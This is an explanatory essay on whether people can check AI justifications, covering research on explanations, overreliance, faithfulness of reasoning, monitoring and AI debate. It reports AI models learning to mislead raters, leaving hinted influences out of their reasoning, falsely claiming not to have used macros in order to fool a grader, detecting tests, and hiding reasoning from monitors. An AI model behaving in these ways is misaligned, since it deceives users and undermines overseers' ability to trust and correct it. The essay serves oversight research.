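Whether a justification is checkable depends partly on who receives it. A chain with 200 shops can run the price trial, but the owner of a single shop has no other shops for comparison. That owner might look at how sales changed after earlier price rises, or pay for a survey, but either would give a less reliable answer. A $3,000 trial may also be worthwhile for a chain that sells 50,000 lamps a year but not for one that sells 500.

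Whether a justification can be checked also depends on what the people checking it know. Fok and Weld draw on research by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, who in 1980 set out when one member of a group can show the others that an answer is right. The members need a shared language or system of mathematics, and enough information to reach a solution within it. Those who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The person who has solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to show them. Laughlin and Alan Ellis later found that groups working on such problems needed only one member with the right answer to solve them. Nobody can show in this way that a particular borrower will repay a loan, because the answer also depends on things that haven't happened yet.

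### Why explanations often fail to catch errors

A good explanation of AI advice should help people tell right advice from wrong. In particular, it should reduce overreliance, which means following AI advice that is wrong.

In the early studies that seemed to show that explanations helped people make better decisions, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) cites one in which people who tried to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

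Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which people and the AI were about equally good, which gave each a chance to make up for the other's mistakes. Some of the 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone except a group who worked alone saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that best supported the answer, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

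On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw explanations did worse when the AI was wrong.

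For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong choice, in the same tone as the arguments for the right ones and about as brief. Someone who couldn't already solve the problem had little to help tell them apart. But on the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

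Fok and Weld, who both worked on that study, argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Most explanations in earlier research instead described how the AI had reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. In one of their examples, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights seem to support the label, and readers have to finish the review to learn that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. Highlighting does make an answer easy to verify when someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names the city.

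In support of this argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. This fits the theory very well, but Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results were already known, and it is not always obvious whether an explanation lets people verify an answer. A stronger test would deliberately vary how hard the answer is to check.

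### When explanations help

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They thought that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that many earlier explanations did not reduce that effort. For example, one AI explained its estimate of the calories in a meal by estimating the calories in each ingredient, but those estimates are about as hard to judge as the total.

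In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, presumably because looking along a line for a crossed wall is much easier than solving a maze that size. When the researchers described the path in words, such as "left, up, right", overreliance was about the same as with no explanation. For one group of 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them followed the wrong advice. People also relied less on wrong advice when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

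The written path through the maze contains the same information as the drawn one. Each step is explicit, and anyone who traced a wrong path would eventually reach a wall. Its only fault is the effort needed to trace it, which was apparently enough to make it useless. A long AI report with a source for every sentence could have the same problem if a reader would need a week to look up all the sources.

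These studies are good evidence that overreliance is not inevitable, since people checked more when checking was easy or paid better. But the studies favoured explanations, because the path always revealed any mistake to someone who looked closely enough. When an AI writes its own justification, the justification may not reveal that the answer is wrong.

Expertise can also make checking easier. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, which makes scores from different tasks comparable. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. Whether people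 or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. At recognising birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people will find it hardest to judge advice on the subjects where they most need it, unless the justification contains something they can check without being experts.

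### Newer models

Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things rather than writing. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers only generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was much the same. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

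This time, unlike in the 2024 result, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. This doesn't show that the explanations helped people catch errors. When an AI is better at a task than the people using it, an explanation that merely persuades them to agree more often will also improve their results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more when the AI alone was better than they were, which is consistent with this possibility. They also describe the analysis as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

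In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The participants had finished high school, and the problems were science and maths questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 language model, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

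The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. Another also saw its reasoning trace, the long working text it produces before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The last two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. One group's explanations argued for the answer, and the other's gave arguments on both sides. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

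| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% correct judgements, so no explanation helped much. The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, as explanations had in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Only giving arguments both for and against an answer noticeably lowered the share of wrong answers people accepted. This makes sense because an argument against an answer gives the reader a place to look for a mistake. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so even the gap between 47% and 58% could be due to chance.

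Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's judgement, but these numbers don't fully support that. The full trace did equally well on overall accuracy. The group that saw no explanation did worst on the researchers' main measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The researchers also report that traces and summaries seemed to help most when people were familiar with a problem, while two-sided arguments seemed to help most when they were not. A physics teacher could probably have checked many of the explanations that these people could only judge by how convincing they seemed.

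Sources seem to help more reliably than explanations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers while supporting reliance on right ones. An explanation written by the same AI may repeat its mistake, but readers can compare the answer with a source.

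Making claims easier to check doesn't guarantee that people will check them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their own program, PaperTrail, with 26 researchers who had to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. The program showed which claims the papers supported and which they didn't. The researchers trusted the AI less than when they had only ordinary citations, but they didn't change its text any more. They were short of time, they found the display cluttered, and editing the text properly was hard work. In the terms of the maze studies, PaperTrail had reduced the effort of checking, but perhaps not by enough.

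### Training AI to sound right

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters can't tell whether an answer is right, this training may reward justifications for sounding right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for this effect.

In one study, researchers had a model answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. A second program, trained on human judgements, scored the arguments, and the researchers trained the model to get higher scores. Then 35 people experienced in careful reading had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. They accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers from before its training and 65% of those from after it. With a different scoring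 program, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. In a similar experiment on computer programs, students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. In all three cases, the training barely improved the model's accuracy.

Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which made the errors easier to spot. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and some included invented statistics that readers found convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that students tended to write, so these easy checks did not expose the mistakes. One program passed every test the students gave it but only 27% of the full set.

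However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The original researchers had cut the stories so short that, for about 87% of the questions, the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The program that scored the model's arguments was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

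When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both programs the full stories, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the original restrictions, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the new answers. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because in practice people who rate AI answers can't read everything either.

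The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that normal training makes AI misleading. But the two studies suggest that it matters a great deal whether the scorer can check an answer. The original model learned to persuade when the scoring program had no story to check against, while the newer model, scored by a program that had the story, learned to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' approval has already led some commercial systems to mislead people.

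*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that training methods that made AI models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, though sometimes by only about two percentage points. Models were also more persuasive when they packed more information into what they wrote. The three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 17 models and 707 political issues.

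This last result is a warning about the four tests, because specific facts and figures make a justification look checkable, and people may find it convincing for that reason even if nobody checks them. An AI could have made up the 12% fall in lamp sales, and the chain would find out only by running the trial.

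## Is the reason an AI gives the real cause of its answer?

If the chain runs its trial and lamp sales fall by 12%, the AI's prediction was right. Its account of how it reached that figure may still be false, because a model can reach a correct answer by one method and describe a different one.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its exact last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude gives the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding.

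Claude's explanation is unfaithful, since it doesn't match the process that produced the answer. It is still a plausible and sound justification, and anyone can check it by carrying the 1 to get 95. A faithful explanation can be a much worse justification. If a model chooses an answer because the user mentioned that a professor favours it, an accurate account of that choice gives little reason to believe the answer.

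Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can't tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted words, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend measuring faithfulness by degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

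To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually change something and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. For example, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal step that represented Texas. When they replaced Texas with California at that step, Claude answered Sacramento instead of Austin, so it had been using that step.

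### Hints that models leave out

In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

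Young gave the same kinds of hint to twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Their rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. But when Young classified the same 10,276 switched answers in three different ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because every test relies on signs of a process that nobody can observe directly.

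Young also searched the models' text for words that acknowledged a hint. These appeared in about 87.5% of the working that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it. A keyword search is weak evidence for this, since an answer may leave out much of the working just to be brief. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

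*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is partly right, since a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find good grounds for it, which the written reasoning could report accurately. However, these tests count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and most people relying on the answer would want to know that it would have been different without the hint.

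Anthropic's tracing study also found a model making up its reasoning. When Claude had to calculate the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer. Someone who tells an AI which plan they prefer and then asks for an analysis may likewise get reasoning constructed to support that plan.

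### Mazes with the wrong working

A model's written working can also be wrong when its answer is right. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studied this with mazes, where a computer can check both the working and the answer. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

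One model was trained on 500,000 mazes and their solutions. A second was also trained on records of how A*, a standard search algorithm, worked through each maze, listing each square it considered and each square it had finished with. The records have a fixed format, so a program can check every line, which nobody can do with dozens of pages of a chatbot's prose. For a third model, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze had its own correct solution but the record for a different maze.

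| What the model learned from | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with valid working | Cave-like mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Solutions and correct working | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Solutions and swapped working | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

None of these models had seen the cave-like mazes in training. On both these and the familiar mazes, the model trained on wrong working did better than the one trained on correct working. When the researchers trained both models further by rewarding correct solutions, the gap on the familiar mazes grew to 99.5% against 89.6%. They also trained a model on correct working for a different type of maze. Further training raised the share of mazes it solved from 56% to 89%, but the share of its working that was valid fell from 81% to 43%.

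These models clearly did better when they wrote something before the answer, but the improvement had little to do with what that text meant to a reader. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that draws on these experiments, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more than its meaning.

These models are tiny and do only one task. The one trained on correct data nearly always wrote valid working when it solved a familiar kind of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they adapted an existing language model, but we can't infer from this how often a chatbot's reasoning is irrelevant to its answer. The experiments show that good results are not evidence of good working. They also suggest that the working becomes less reliable on hard problems. In a separate test with a smaller training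 set, the model solved only 16% of the hardest mazes, and about half of its correct solutions came with invalid working.

### Why people still read the reasoning

Many safety researchers think written reasoning is useful for overseeing AI even though it is often unfaithful. A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each word it writes. On a long problem, it often has to write down intermediate results to use later, and people can read them too. In some arithmetic problems, for example, models work out the partial answers as they write them down. An elaborate fraud would also be harder to plan without writing down the steps. Adding two numbers or following a hint takes much less calculation, so the experiments with hints test the kind of task where written reasoning is least necessary.

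Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that an AI's stated reasoning can be very informative even if it doesn't exactly match the internal process, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that matters for safety.

The argument holds only if the task is hard enough that the model needs to write its reasoning down. The text must also mean what it appears to mean, but Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide reasoning steps in text that looks ordinary. Finally, developers must avoid training the reasoning to look good, because a model that is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

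Reasoning can be unfaithful even if developers leave it alone during training. They usually reward only correct answers, so nothing in the training directly rewards accurate reasoning, as the mazes showed. Chen and colleagues found that when such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

The first condition may also be getting harder to meet. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could become less effective. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives two recent examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than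 earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Turning internal activity into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will have to look for it inside them. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate these into English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. The full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), reports that the reconstructions captured 60%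 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method of tracing its calculations supported this. A user would have got the right answer but would have been misled into thinking it came from the tool.

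In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task during training without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. According to the translations, this was a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model did not mention a grader in its reasoning or its answer.

The translations also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often detected that it was being tested. They showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results may not show how it will behave in real use.

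A translation is itself an explanation written by a model, so it too may be unfaithful. To check this, the researchers edited some translations and converted them back into activations. In one case, Claude had been about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". When they changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse and adjusted Claude's activations to match, Claude ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. The successful edits are better evidence than the reconstruction score because they show that the translation had identified something that influenced what Claude wrote.

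Many details in the translations are wrong. One translation for the rhyme quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on broad themes, especially those that recur, and look for independent evidence. In another test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% without them. The method is also expensive, and Anthropic considers it impractical to translate every word of a long transcript. Still, Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy ways of monitoring models' activations directly, because models may write down less of their reasoning.

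### When the real cause matters

When people can test every claim in a justification and the conclusion follows from those claims, the justification establishes the result even if the AI reached it another way. For example, a proof assistant can check every step of a proof, so nobody needs to know how an AI found the proof to know that it is valid. Similarly, people can check the lamp's cost against the invoices and redo the arithmetic of the price rise, wherever the AI got its figures.

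The prediction that competitors will not respond is different, because the chain can't test it beforehand. On the earlier figures, the price rise is worthwhile on average if the chance of a response is below about 62%. Suppose the AI puts the chance at 20%. This estimate is useful evidence if it reflects how competitors reacted to past price rises, but it only repeats the manager's own belief if the AI arrived at it because the manager had remarked that competitors never react. The AI could give the same paragraph about the market in either case. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion only 54% of the time.

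The manager can check this without relying on the AI's account of itself by borrowing the method of the hint experiments and asking again in a new conversation, either leaving out the remark or saying the opposite. If the estimate jumps to 70%, the AI was probably following the manager. If it stays at 20%, the AI wasn't just repeating the manager's view, though the estimate could still be wrong.

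The AI's aims also matter because they can influence which true claims it mentions. An AI set up to maximise revenue would advise against the price rise, because a thousand lamps at $100 bring in $100,000, while 880 at $110 bring in only $96,800. It could correctly say that the rise would reduce both sales and revenue, and leave out that profit would go up by $4,000. Checking each claim would not reveal the problem. The manager would have to notice that the claims are about revenue when the chain cares about profit, which is easier if they know what the AI was set up to do.

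In some decisions, people need to know the real cause even when the result is right. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether an offender will commit another crime, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. The explanation might accurately list the offender's previous convictions when the prediction actually depended on the offender's race. The judge could check every conviction against court records without discovering this.

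## Can an argument too long for anyone to follow still be checked?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a dilemma in an interview when he worked at OpenAI. Suppose an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can build the accelerator anyway and see whether it works, or refuse because they don't understand the argument. If they always refuse, they give up everything an AI could do that depends on reasoning people can't understand.

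A long argument may be impractical for a person to check even if every step is easy. Someone who checked one step a minute for eight hours a day would need almost six years to get through a million steps.

One way to check such an argument is to divide it into parts and give each part to someone who can judge it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition, in which a person splits a hard task into smaller ones, each of which a person can finish in a reasonable time. For the accelerator, one person might check whether the magnets can bend the beam enough, and another whether the power supply can run the magnets. In a related method, iterated amplification, AI systems do the smaller tasks. A person starts with an AI weak enough to supervise, uses several copies of it as assistants on harder questions, and trains the next AI on the answers.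 People have some reason to trust the AI systems that check the parts, because people supervised each stage of training with help from the previous stage's AI.

But dividing an argument doesn't reduce the number of steps somebody has to check. Debate is an attempt to find the few steps that matter.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge who knows less than they do. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

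"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up. The judge should not stop it earlier, because Bali looked like the obvious choice before the passport came up, and Alaska looked better until Bob mentioned the express service.

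Many relevant facts never come up, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. The debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who leaves it loses. If Alice had responded to the suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have admitted that Alaska was not the best choice.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent only needs to find one part that fails and steer the debate towards it. Irving and colleagues hope that AI systems trained by debating copies of themselves will learn that honest arguments win.

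Counting primes shows how much work a debate can save. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice says there are 78,500. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, but hers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which takes at most 20 divisions. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up at each step and test that one number.

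### What the comparison with computers shows

To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program that never makes mistakes. Working alone, the program can answer only questions that are quick to answer, a class called P. If an AI proposes answers for it to check, the program can also handle NP, the class of questions whose answers are quick to check, such as whether a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Each further round of replies may let it settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. One example is which player would win a perfectly played game of Go with a limit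 on the number of moves.

This is a mathematical theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is always right. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to answer all these questions. The theorem still shows that, in principle, a weak judge is not always an obstacle. It doesn't address whether people are good enough judges, or whether training would produce nearly perfect debaters.

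Irving and colleagues give several reasons to doubt human judges. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may also reject a premise that both debaters know to be true. And many conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence taken together, while debaters examine only one closely.

Another example from Irving and colleagues is a proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a single inference, which may use words the judge has never seen. Suppose they agree that there is only one "forgetful functor" of a certain kind, that it has only one "left adjoint", and that this left adjoint is the "free functor". The judge can conclude that there is only one free functor without knowing what any of these things are. Alice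 can't move her objection to another page, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, because one debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but has a flaw the other misses.

### Debates with real judges

Irving and colleagues ran a first test with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one right and one wrong. They took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw only four or six pixels in total. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit.

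| Pixels revealed | Chosen at random | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar has to keep to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped much more when the liar had to commit to a digit at the start, just as Alice had to name the page with the first mistake. But the liar could not fake pixels, while in most real disputes the debaters can also make false statements that the judge has no direct way to check.

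In later experiments, human judges mostly answered questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not, or had seen only briefly. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not make the judges more accurate. But in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three differences that may explain the conflicting results. In the 2023 study, debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, judges could question the debaters, and judges could not read the story at all.

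AI systems can do the debating too. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that people answered 88% of questions correctly after reading a debate between AI models, compared with 60% without any help. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This is encouraging, given evidence that training a single AI to persuade people can make its wrong answers harder to spot. The 2024 study of self-play similarly found that model judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win debates, but not when an adviser had trained to persuade them without an opponent.

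These results depend partly on the use of stories that the judge hasn't read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues point out in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) that the justifications in such experiments consist mainly of verified quotations. A debater can choose quotations misleadingly but can't invent them. The debaters also have an advantage because they have read the story, not because they reason better than the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate gave mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

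The 2026 experiment with Indian entrance exam questions is closer to Christiano's dilemma, because the participants usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Seeing arguments on both sides may have helped them reject wrong answers, but one model wrote both sides and neither side could reply to the other, so this was not a real debate.

### Errors that nobody can find

When Alice miscounted the primes, Bob could beat her because he knew the right count for each half. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what can happen when the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but not where the error is. They had been running debates between people, many about physics problems.

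They found ways to deal with several other tricks. For example, a dishonest debater might make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. To prevent this with AI debaters, they would save a copy of the debater when it made the statement. The opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy would not know which answer would help.

They had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime but don't find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges, and says of each one that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these million statements is false, but neither debater knows which one. A judge who could check a thousand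 ranges chosen at random would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the false statement.

This is a strange way to argue about primes, and Barnes and Christiano accept that it would probably not fool anyone. But they found that debaters could build the same kind of argument for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments looked much more like honest ones.

Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere but that it is hard to find, which is what an honest opponent would say about a false argument. In both cases, nearly every step the judge looks at is correct. Being confident about each step doesn't help the judge much either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is 37%.

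Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust a long argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. Random checks could do this if the argument were short enough, or if it would fail only when many of its parts were wrong. For example, if a conclusion is wrong, and could be wrong only if at least a tenth of its supporting claims were false, checking 50 of those claims at random would find a false one more than 99% of the time.

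Some people think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that can be checked line by line. An experienced engineer may be right to be 90% confident that a bridge needs repairs without being able to write out such an argument for a layperson. The engineer's confidence comes from having seen many bridges, and an argument for a layperson would have to replace that experience with explicit steps. An AI may have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a version of the AI's argument that people could check may be too long even for the AI to produce, although the AI's own version is short.

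In the original theory, the honest side might also have needed an exponential number of steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against an opponent that can use exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so the method doesn't help when an argument in that form is too long to write.

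### Making the other side find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The prover earns a reward if it is right about the direction, and the reward is larger when the error is larger. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

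Suppose a dishonest prover's argument needs ten claims to be true, and exactly one is false, but the prover has hidden the flaw so well that neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that the argument fails. To win much, the prover has to find an estimate that is badly wrong. Because the prover can't identify the false claim, whichever one it picks is probably true, and the 90% estimate is then only ten percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

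This makes an honest prover's job harder. If a true conclusion depends on all of 1,000 steps, an estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. Each estimate is nearly correct, but the estimator can still claim that the argument almost certainly fails, because the 0.1% chances of error add up to 100% if no two errors occur together. The rules therefore favour an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its steps can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

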